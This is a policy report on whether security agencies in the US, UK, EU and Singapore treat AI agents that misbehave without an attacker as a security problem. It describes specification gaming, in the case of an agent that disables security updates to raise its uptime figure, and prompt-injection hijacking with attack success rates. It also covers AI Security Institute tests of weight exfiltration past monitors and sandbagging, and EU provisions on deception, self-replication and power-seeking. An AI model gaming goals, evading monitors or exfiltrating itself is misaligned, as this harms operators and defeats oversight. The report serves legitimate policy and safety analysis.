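# How security agencies in the US, UK, EU and Singapore treat AI agents that misbehave without an attacker

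## What it means for agent misbehaviour to be in scope

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human approval at each step. For example, an agent with the right permissions can log in to a server and change its settings, whereas a chatbot can explain how to do so. In 2025 and 2026, cyber security and AI agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore published their first guidance on agents. Much of it deals with attackers who trick an agent or take it over. But an agent can also take a harmful or unauthorised action that no attacker induced and no operator asked for. This report uses the term "model-initiated misbehaviour" for such actions, and the agencies differ on whether they are a security problem.

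### Why cyber agencies began to write about agents

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, issued in 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. NIST limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners, describes further attributes, including permissions, measurable goals such as minimising a server's downtime, and metrics by which the designer judges performance. Goals and metrics matter for this report because an agent can score well on a metric in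 a way its operator never wanted.

In the United States, agent misbehaviour entered official work largely through agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent's behaviour. An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from staff of what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST. Hijacking is usually done by prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or code repository that the agent will read. The attacker may want the agent to send out the user's sensitive data, as CAISI explained in a later post, or to download and run malicious code. Hijacking fits the established meaning of cyber security because, as in conventional hacking, an outsider gets past a barrier and makes someone else's system work for them.

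The other reason was agents' access. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, traces the new risks to what agents can do and to the tools and data they can reach. An agent that can read a mailbox, run code and approve a payment has roughly the same access as a member of staff, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

### What security protects, and against whom

Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality (only people with permission can see the information), integrity (nobody improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (people can access it when needed). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security uses the term to mean protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction in order to provide the same three properties.

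That wording does not require an attacker. The same part of the Code defines an "incident" as an event that actually or imminently jeopardises one of the properties without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. A clerk can cause an incident by emailing a payroll file to the wrong address.

Even so, officials tend to start from the attacker when they explain cyber security to the public. The NI Cyber Security Centre, which advises people and organisations in Northern Ireland, defines cyber security as how they reduce the risk of a cyber attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it leads the country's defence against advanced cyber threats, but it also offers help when "services are disrupted", which could cover causes other than an attack.

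Risk specialists have long taken a wider view. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) has four types of threat source:

- hostile cyber or physical attacks
- human errors
- structural failures of equipment, software or environmental controls that the organisation runs
- disasters, accidents and failures beyond its control

NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline. The cause might be a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The event is the same each time, and all five causes belong in the risk assessment. Security practice has traditionally focused on attackers but has also covered a good deal of error and malfunction, so an agency that wants to exclude agent failures without an attacker from its guidance cannot justify this by tradition alone.

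### One harm with three causes

Suppose a company tells an agent to maximise a server's uptime, and the agent turns off security updates. Updates often need a reboot, so the server stays up for longer without them, but it also keeps every flaw they would have fixed. (This example is adapted from the joint guidance of May 2026.)

In the first version, an attacker has hidden instructions in a troubleshooting web page, where a human reader can't see them. The agent opens the page while investigating a slow restart and follows the instructions to disable the update service. This is agent hijacking by prompt injection, and the attacker can later exploit an unpatched flaw.

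In the second version there is no attacker, but the operator wrote a poor instruction. "Don't let this server go down before the quarter closes" could mean "prevent faults" or "allow no restarts of any kind", and the agent acts on the stricter reading.

In the third version, the operator asked for high uptime and meant a healthy server, and company rules require prompt patching. The agent finds in the logs that most of the downtime comes from reboots after updates, so it disables the updates and its uptime figure improves. Nobody suggested this, and no sensible reading of the instruction together with the rules calls for it. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In effect, the agent pursues a misaligned objective, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The model is uncompromised, meaning that no attacker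 has poisoned its training data, planted a backdoor in it or hijacked it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls aimed at each of these causes, and the controls have little in common.

| Version | What led the agent to turn off updates | A control aimed at that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Hidden text on a web page | Filters that detect prompt injection |
| Ambiguity | An instruction with two plausible readings | Clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules |
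| Shortcut | The agent's own search for higher uptime | Adversarial testing for specification gaming |

On the server, the versions may look identical, since the log shows the same account running the same command. To tell them apart, an investigator has to recover what the agent had read and exactly what the operator had told it. Even then, the line between ambiguity and shortcut is open to challenge, because any instruction could be called ambiguous unless it lists everything the agent must not do. Every shortcut would then be the operator's mistake. One more sentence, "keep security updates on", might indeed have prevented the harm, but the operator would have to foresee each shortcut. Even with that sentence in place, the agent might install the updates and put off indefinitely the reboot that makes them take effect. People also use agents precisely so that they don't have to spell everything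 out. The joint guidance counts "accomplishing underspecified objectives" among the features that set agents apart from earlier systems.

Real cases can mix the two. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to specification gaming and also listed ambiguous instructions among the factors that make unsafe actions more likely.

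The hijacked agent and the ambiguous instruction fit easily into NIST's four threat sources, as a hostile attack and a human error. The shortcut is harder to place. The nearest category is structural failure, but no component has broken, and the agent is doing well by its own metric. Unlike a faulty power supply, the agent may also find a way around a safeguard. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries who change their timing, target or method to get around security controls. An agent that still has the goal of maximising uptime may similarly find another way to avoid reboots after someone locks the update settings, and the joint guidance includes a warning that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Because the shortcut starts like an accident but can continue despite safeguards, as an attack can, an agency could reasonably classify it as either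 or neither.

### Four answers an agency can give

The shortcut version is the test case, and there are four things an agency can do with it in a guidance document.

An agency's guidance can name the risk explicitly by listing misaligned objectives or specification gaming among the dangers of agents. A security team that follows the guidance then has to plan for an agent that takes a shortcut to meet an uptime target, just as it plans for prompt injection.

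An agency can cover the risk only where the agent's behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, as NIST did in its January 2026 request. How much this leaves out depends on how broadly one reads the three properties. A broad reading seems better, and it covers the uptime case. The agent changed the server's configuration without approval, which is a matter of integrity, and NIST's wording requires only a threat, not actual damage. A strict reader could conclude that the agent has done no damage yet, since availability has gone up for now and confidentiality is intact until somebody breaks in. If the server belonged to a US federal agency, the breach of patching policy alone would make the event an incident under the U.S. Code. The condition more clearly excludes an agent that is meant to raise customer satisfaction scores and sends the survey only to customers who are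 already happy. That agent games its goal just as plainly, but every record stays secret, correct and available.

An agency can also exclude the risk but still recommend controls that happen to reduce it. For example, it might say that its guidance covers AI security but not AI safety, and then advise operators to give agents few permissions and to require human approval before any change to a server's configuration. Operators who follow this advice may well prevent the shortcut, but the agency hasn't told them to test for it or to report it as a security incident.

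Finally, the agency can leave the risk to another body, such as a regulator of AI models. This is sensible if that body addresses the risk and has some authority over the company that runs the agent. If its powers cover only the developers of the largest models, the company with the unpatched server may get no advice from either body.

Some texts are unclear about whether agent misbehaviour is in scope. A reader then has to infer the answer from the definitions and examples, and that answer is tentative.

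### Why scope, threats and controls need separate readings

Three parts of a guidance document are relevant to whether it covers agent misbehaviour. The scope statement sets out which risks the agency covers and which it leaves out. The threat list contains the kinds of harm or attack the agency expects. The security controls are the measures it recommends to prevent, limit or detect harm, such as restricted permissions, logging or human approval.

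These parts serve different purposes, so they can be inconsistent. Officials write a scope statement partly to mark the limits of their own responsibility, but they draw up a threat list from research and past incidents, which may fall outside those limits. An agency can disclaim AI safety in its scope statement and later warn of agents that deceive their operators, so a reader who stopped at the scope statement would wrongly conclude that agent misbehaviour was out of scope. An agency can also promise to deal with risks from agent behaviour but recommend only filters for hostile text, which would do nothing about the uptime shortcut.

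The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's introduction to its guidance contains a milder tension. It starts from users' need to trust that AI "functions as originally intended", which is broad enough to cover an agent that turns off updates on its own. But its example of how to assess risk is to map an agent's workflow and look for places where "threat actors" could exploit vulnerabilities, and someone who did only that might never notice that the agent could turn off updates.

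Controls are the weakest evidence of the three, because many of them work whatever the cause. An agent without permission to change update settings cannot change them, whether it is manipulated by an attacker, misdirected by a careless operator or pursuing a metric. When the NCSC published interim advice on agents in August 2026, it recommended isolated environments, human oversight and tight limits on access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the purpose as limiting the impact of "unintended or malicious activity". A document can therefore include such controls even if the agency does not regard attacker-free misbehaviour as its business. A control that makes sense only against specification gaming is much stronger evidence that it does.

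### The bodies

Ten bodies in the four jurisdictions matter most. Three are AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They are CAISI in the US, the AI Security Institute in the UK and the AI Safety Institute in Singapore.

| Jurisdiction | Body | What it does | Strictly a security agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models and develops guidelines, as part of NIST in the Department of Commerce | No |
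| US | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| US | National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers signals intelligence and secures national security systems | Yes |
| UK | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Acts as national technical authority for cyber security, within the intelligence agency GCHQ | Yes |
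| UK | AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and studies their risks, within the technology ministry | No |
| EU | European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) | Advises EU institutions and member states on cyber security | Yes |
| EU | AI Office | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, within the European Commission | No |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency (CSA) | Leads national cyber security | Yes |
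| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Regulates and promotes the digital and media industries | No |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Researches the testing and safety of AI, from a university base | No |

The Australian Signals Directorate is a security agency outside the four jurisdictions, but its guidance on agents also counts as US and UK guidance because CISA, the NSA and the NCSC co-wrote it.

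The yes-or-no column simplifies what these institutions do. The UK's AI Security Institute has security in its name but is a research body. CAISI describes its mission as measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and its parent, NIST, writes information security standards that US federal agencies have to follow. In Singapore, CSA released a paper on securing agents in October 2025, and IMDA released a non-binding governance framework for them in January 2026. Inside Privacy treats the two as companion documents for organisations that use agents.

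## January to summer 2025: Britain and America turn from AI safety to AI security

At the start of 2025 Britain and America each had an AI Safety Institute. By early June both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The change could matter a good deal for agents that misbehave unprompted. "AI safety" has usually included the risk that a system does harm without anyone attacking or misusing it, whereas many people take "security" to mean protection against an adversary.

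### The British announcement

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would focus on. In each example, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The release does not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

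In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, however, Kyle said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". He also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

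Ten days later Kyle repeated this warning to Parliament in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee and in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). In the statement, he called the institute "critical to this mission" and said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In the letter, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department were already dealing with bias and discrimination.

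When Kyle said in the speech that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", he was talking about countries. He went on to say that the institute would test models regardless of which jurisdiction they came from. The line could be read as a promise to treat a misbehaving model in the same way as a hacker, but he didn't mean it that way.

The press release and the speech imply different ideas of security. In the release, the institute covers a risk because somebody could use AI to commit a crime or carry out an attack. In the speech, it covers a risk because the harm could be very serious, so loss of control qualifies even without an attacker. The institute's research is good evidence of which idea it adopted.

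### What the British institute went on to study

In March 2025, less than a month after the speech, the AI Security Institute published *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a blog post about its technical work that concentrates on misuse and loss of control. The institute was hiring for one team to counter misuse and two, called Control and Alignment, to counter loss of control. The institute said it split the work this way because developers don't design misuse safeguards to withstand a misaligned model that deliberately subverts them.

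In May the AI Security Institute published its full agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, which has six risk areas. Several match the press release, such as cyber misuse and criminal misuse. Another, autonomous systems, includes AI systems "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". The team responsible planned to research how far models are misaligned, for example whether they tend to preserve themselves or get around controls. It had already built a benchmark of 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one test the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

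The Control team assumed that nobody can yet guarantee that an AI's goals match what people intend, so it asked whether the safeguards around a model would hold if its goals were wrong. In a typical test, researchers give an agent a legitimate main task and a harmful side task, such as leaking secrets or sabotaging safety research. A red team, playing the adversary, tries to get the side task past the monitors. If a determined red team fails, the developer has some evidence that a misaligned model of similar ability would fail too.

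That evidence depends on further assumptions. The AI Security Institute sketched the argument a developer might make before using an agent inside its own company. The developer would have to show that the red team had brought out the model's full ability to steal data, and that the safeguards would work at least as well in real use as in the tests. It would also have to estimate the chance of a leak cautiously from the results. A model could undermine the first claim by deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and the institute planned further tests for this.

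This work is called security and uses security methods, but with the model in place of the human attacker. The institute also planned to study which lessons from traditional security, which deals with human threats, apply to controlling agents. In this work, the institute therefore treats an uncompromised model as a security problem.

The research is mostly about much more serious cases than the agent that turned off security updates to improve its uptime figure. The Control team concentrates on agents inside the companies that build the most advanced models, where an agent might reach sensitive code and infrastructure. The Alignment team has similar concerns. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, published by the AI Security Institute, describes the team's subject as systems that autonomously pursue a course of action that could lead to "egregious harm", outside human control. The agenda lists reward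 hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its trainers didn't want, as a possible topic for alignment research. That is the closest it comes to the uptime case. A company that wanted advice on an ordinary office agent would have found little it could use.

Still, the AI Security Institute continued to work on misalignment after it was renamed. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control. The institute also ran a grant programme, the Alignment Project, for research into safety and security risks from misaligned AI. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) announced that the programme was funding 60 projects and had reached £27 million in total funding.

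### The American announcement

The US change came on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI the tasks of helping to write voluntary guidelines for the security of AI systems, making testing agreements with developers and comparing American systems with those of adversaries. CAISI would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Its evaluations of national security threats would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

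Unlike the British government, the department didn't list subjects that the institute would give up. Its statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name and doesn't mention loss of control or misalignment. Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but unlike Kyle, he didn't warn about the models themselves. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would still evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems, though the department's own phrase was "vulnerabilities and threats".

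One task in the statement, on "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", comes closest to covering a misbehaving model. That description might fit a model that hid its actions from its operator without an attacker's involvement. But the US Department of Commerce applied it to adversaries' AI systems, in a sentence that also covers foreign influence. The concern therefore seems to be what a hostile state might have built into a model, which would exclude an American model with no backdoor.

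The list of demonstrable risks leaves room for others, because it is introduced with "such as". If testers showed in an experiment that a model reliably disables safeguards to meet a target, they could call that risk demonstrable. The word "demonstrable" still makes it harder to justify work on dangers that researchers expect but can't yet produce in a test. In 2025, much of the concern about loss of control was about such dangers.

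CAISI's later publications fit the new mandate. The centre described agent hijacking as a key area of focus and reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable than leading American ones.

### What the law allows

A minister can rename an institute more easily than change an agency's legal powers, so it is useful to check the statutes to see how much the announcements could determine.

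The AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 noted that the government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing but that no AI safety bill had yet appeared. Kyle could therefore redirect it by announcement, and a successor could do the same. By contrast, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 lets CAISI's parent, NIST, support measurement research and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. A single item on the Act's list of subjects covers the safety and robustness of AI systems, including control and the ability to withstand adversarial attacks. NIST can therefore study the uptime shortcut without first deciding whether it is a security problem, and Lutnick's announcement didn't change that.

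CISA has a narrower remit. The Homeland Security Act defines a cybersecurity risk as threats to information systems, vulnerabilities in them and the consequences of unauthorised access, use, disruption or modification. An agent that changes a server's settings against company rules could well cause an unauthorised modification, and the definition doesn't require a human to be responsible. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat fits such an agent less well, because it refers to an unauthorised "effort" to damage a system's security, confidentiality, integrity or availability, which suggests that somebody is trying to do damage. Congress probably didn't have AI agents in mind, though one could argue that an agent trying to avoid reboots is also making an effort.

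The NSA's interest depends mainly on whose system is at risk. A 1990 presidential directive made its director the national manager for the security of national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. If an AI agent on one of these networks begins to evade its restrictions, the NSA has a legitimate interest whether or not an attacker caused it.

The NCSC acts under the powers of its parent, GCHQ. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ give advice on protecting information, and it neither defines cyber security nor limits the advice to attacks. The UK government says that the NCSC's role as national technical authority includes AI, but neither the Act nor this statement settles whether that role covers AI agents that misbehave without an attacker.

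None of these laws seems to forbid an agency from treating an AI agent's misbehaviour as a security risk when no attacker is involved. CISA would have to justify doing so most carefully, while NIST would hardly have to justify it at all. If NIST's early texts leave the subject out, it must be for some reason other than the law.

### Early American work: hijacking and a taxonomy of attacks

NIST published its technical post on agent hijacking on 17 January 2025, five months before the American institute became CAISI. The current version, updated that December, credits CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute by their new names. So the two institutes were already working together on attacks when both still had "safety" in their names.

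The post covers only hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open test framework from ETH Zurich, to test agents powered by the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task from its user but comes across text with instructions for a malicious one. It fails if it completes the malicious task. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. American and British testers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best worked 81% of the time.

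Repetition also made attacks more effective. On a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that takes a harmful shortcut only occasionally, but CAISI used it only for attacks. Its measure also can't detect such a shortcut, because an agent that ignored every planted instruction but turned off the server's updates on its own initiative would get a perfect score for resisting hijacking.

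In March, NIST followed with a broader reference work, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks on AI systems by features such as the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Its team included one member from each of the two institutes. The report notes that design and implementation flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use", but excludes such failures from its scope.

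The threat list includes "Misaligned Outputs", which refers to outputs an attacker has caused, though the name could suggest a model that pursues the wrong goal on its own. Vassilev and colleagues list it under integrity violations, which they define as attacks that make a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. Their short section on agents is likewise about hijackers who run malicious code or steal data.

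Because no defence against prompt injection is complete, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. A designer might treat the model as an untrusted component, or use several models with different permissions. These controls would also restrain a model that goes wrong without an attacker. But an operator who can rule out hostile input might conclude that the controls are unnecessary, even though the server agent could still find its shortcut while reading only the company's own logs.

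NIST's taxonomy focuses on attacks because adversarial machine learning is by definition the study of attacks, so it would be unfair to conclude that NIST thinks only attacks matter. Vassilev and colleagues also leave open whether AI security includes important questions that neither adversarial machine learning nor conventional cyber security covers.

### The UK Code of Practice

Britain's first text of this kind, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), came out on 31 January, two weeks before the renaming. The code is voluntary and was meant for any organisation that builds or runs AI. It has thirteen principles and was to serve as the basis for a global standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Its scope statement treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the government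 consultation that led to the code, addressed cyber risks to AI and excluded wider issues such as safety, but the code itself does not contain that exclusion.

The threats named in the code are mostly attacks, such as data poisoning (planting bad data in a model's training set), indirect prompt injection and techniques for extracting private training data. Its security controls are broader, and several could stop or expose the uptime shortcut, depending on how an operator applies them. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

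| Provision | Status in the code | Likely effect on the uptime shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2: systems withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure | Required | Unclear, since the inputs are ordinary and the agent appears to work |
| 2.6: the AI system gets only the permissions it needs | Required | Strong, unless the agent needs access to update settings for its job |
| 4.3: technical measures support human oversight where it serves as a risk control | Required | Strong if a person has to approve configuration changes |
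| 12.2: operators analyse logs for unexpected behaviour | Recommended | May reveal the shortcut after the event |
| 12.4: developers and operators watch for changes in behaviour that could affect security | Recommended | Weak if the agent has taken the shortcut from the first day |

In Provision 12.2, the UK government gives two possible causes of unexpected behaviour, data poisoning and data drift. Drift happens when the data a system receives gradually becomes different from the data it was trained on, and it needs no attacker. The government therefore accepts that a model can go wrong by itself and that security staff should watch for this. But drift makes a model less accurate, and the server agent has a different problem, because it competently pursues the wrong aim.

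The accompanying *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* goes a little further and lists "excessive agency" among the common threats. The technology department commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and NCSC officials reviewed each draft. It defines excessive agency as an AI system's ability to make decisions or take actions beyond its intended scope, which may lead to unintended consequences or misuse. The definition does not require an attacker, and an agent with unnecessary control over update settings would meet it.

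There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. First, Sotiropoulos introduces the list as examples of threats linked to vulnerabilities that could lead to attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability, so he may have been thinking of excessive agency as an opening for an attacker. Second, the term concerns how much an agent can do, and a server agent whose job includes managing updates can misuse its agency even when it has only as much as its operator intended. Of these early texts, the guide comes closest to covering an uncompromised model that misbehaves, but none of them names a misaligned objective as a threat.

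### A new policy or a new name?

Commentators disagreed about how much the renamings changed. Carvao (2025) argued in a July opinion piece that the American renaming was a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness, rather than bureaucratic housekeeping. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and as a sign of bipartisan support for that mission.

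In Britain, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* disputes this. It treats the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security, which brings its own risks.

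The British evidence suggests that the government continued to support work on misalignment. Its institute hired two teams for the subject within a month, which the government is unlikely to have allowed if it wanted to abandon that work. The AI Now Institute may still be right about defence, since an institute can study loss of control and also move closer to the armed forces.

The American case is harder to judge. Carvao's reading fits the June statement, which centres CAISI's work on competition with other countries and leaves out loss of control. MacKenzie's fits the institute's technical work on agents, which was about attackers both before the renaming and for the rest of the year. Both could be right if the institute's published work on agents had never dealt much with misalignment and the new mandate gave it no reason to start.

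Yet "security" turned out to cover more than the June statement suggested. In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to deal with uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. MeriTalk, a trade publication, described the request as part of the administration's effort to move NIST from evaluating existential risk towards good security practice.

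## From July 2025: the EU gives loss of control to its AI Office

On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it must always assess the risk that people lose control of them. The EU therefore recognised early that a model can be dangerous without an attacker. But it gave the subject to its AI Office, which regulates models, rather than to ENISA, its cyber security agency. As a result, these developers have to look for the tendency behind the uptime shortcut, while a company whose server goes unpatched has to work out what to do from more general security rules.

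### The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Under *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

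- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cyber security protection

The cyber security duty is to protect the model, for example from theft of its weights. If the model itself pursues a misaligned objective, the developer has to deal with that as a systemic risk. Recital 110 of the Act supports this reading, though recitals only explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, and don't create duties. The recital mentions both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as risks that need attention. It also links systemic risk to a model's autonomy and access to tools, both of which matter for agents.

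The Act reserves the word "systemic" for risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale from the model to the products built on it. One company's unpatched server falls far short of this. But if the same model ran servers at thousands of companies and disabled updates at a tenth of them, a single flaw in the model would expose hundreds of companies at once, which could reasonably be called systemic. The developer can't know which case applies without measuring how often its model takes such shortcuts.

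### How the Code of Practice defines loss of control

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. (Yoshua Bengio also led the international report that Peter Kyle cited in Munich.) According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that the chapter says developers must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

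Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They list several ways this could happen, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed, none of which requires an attacker.

The uptime shortcut does not meet this definition on its own, because an administrator who notices it can turn the updates back on and shut the agent down. However, the chapter also requires developers to look at where systemic risks come from. Samwald and colleagues separate what a model is able to do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. Their list of propensities includes hallucination and discriminatory bias, but several entries are more relevant to agents:

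- misalignment with human intent
- "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have
- harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking
- collusion with other AI systems

Misalignment with human intent describes the uptime agent well, because its operator wanted a healthy server but the agent delivered only a high uptime figure. A developer who follows the code therefore has a reason to test for this behaviour, even if each case is minor.

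The developer then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It works out scenarios in which the risk could lead to harm and tests the model with tools and supporting software like those it will have in use, so a model that customers will run as an agent needs to be tested as one. The developer compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. CSET explains that this cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable. Possible safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, releasing it in stages and protecting the other safeguards from the model's attempts to subvert them. The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on the model and continues to monitor the model after release.

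The procedure's main weakness is that developers choose their own tiers. Two companies whose models disable safeguards equally often could reach opposite conclusions about whether that matters. A developer could also treat shortcuts taken to maintain uptime as an ordinary reliability problem and concentrate on rarer but more serious behaviour, such as a model copying itself. That would be a defensible use of its testers' time, since the chapter is meant to prevent large-scale harm.

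The chapter's separate security commitments are mostly about theft of model weights, but Samwald and colleagues also include the model itself among possible insider threats, in case it tries to smuggle out its own weights or sabotage the developer's work. They recommend running models in isolated environments. As in the British institute's Control research, these measures protect the developer's own systems and do little to protect a customer's server.

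Few companies have to do any of this. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, chairs of the groups that drafted the chapter said they had assumed the systemic risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

### Reporting incidents to the AI Office

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers malfunctions, so a developer may have to report harm that no attacker caused. But the incident must lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that turned off security updates would not have caused a serious incident unless one of these harms followed. If criminals later used an unpatched flaw to shut down a hospital, the agent's action might count as an indirect cause, which the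 definition includes.

The code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cyber security breach. The code counts a model's removal of its own weights as such a breach, in the same category as a cyber attack. For that one behaviour, it treats misconduct by an uncompromised model as a cyber security incident.

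A developer can report only what it hears about, and in the hospital case most of the evidence would be in the hospital's logs. The Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to tell the provider about serious incidents, and requires the provider to tell national authorities. The EU has postponed those duties, and an agent that maintains ordinary office servers would probably not be high-risk anyway.

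### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, access to models or recalls until 2 August 2026, so that developers had time to work with the AI Office. The Office can now investigate developers, require them to reduce risks and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. In extreme cases, it can take a model off the EU market.

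Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, and Article 55 requires it to show the Commission that it has met its duties by other adequate means. It could argue for a narrower definition of loss of control than the code's, but it would still have to explain what it had done about the control problems in Recital 110.

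By December 2026 the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show how seriously it will take small examples of misalignment. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI help little with agents because they are meant to settle which models and companies the rules cover. Their main test, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, is whether a model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The 2024 Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent is subject to the rules for the model inside it and, depending on its use, the rules for high-risk systems.

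### ENISA could cover agent misbehaviour but has written about attackers

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which sets ENISA's mandate, would allow the agency to write about the uptime shortcut. The Act defines a cyber threat as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm network and information systems or their users. This definition does not mention intent, so it covers an agent that turns off updates, which could harm a system. ENISA therefore has a broader legal basis for addressing such behavior than CISA has in the United States.

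In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 law with one that would give ENISA a larger role. ENISA was still citing the 2019 law in its publications in July. That law is already worded broadly enough for ENISA to advise on misbehaving agents without new powers.

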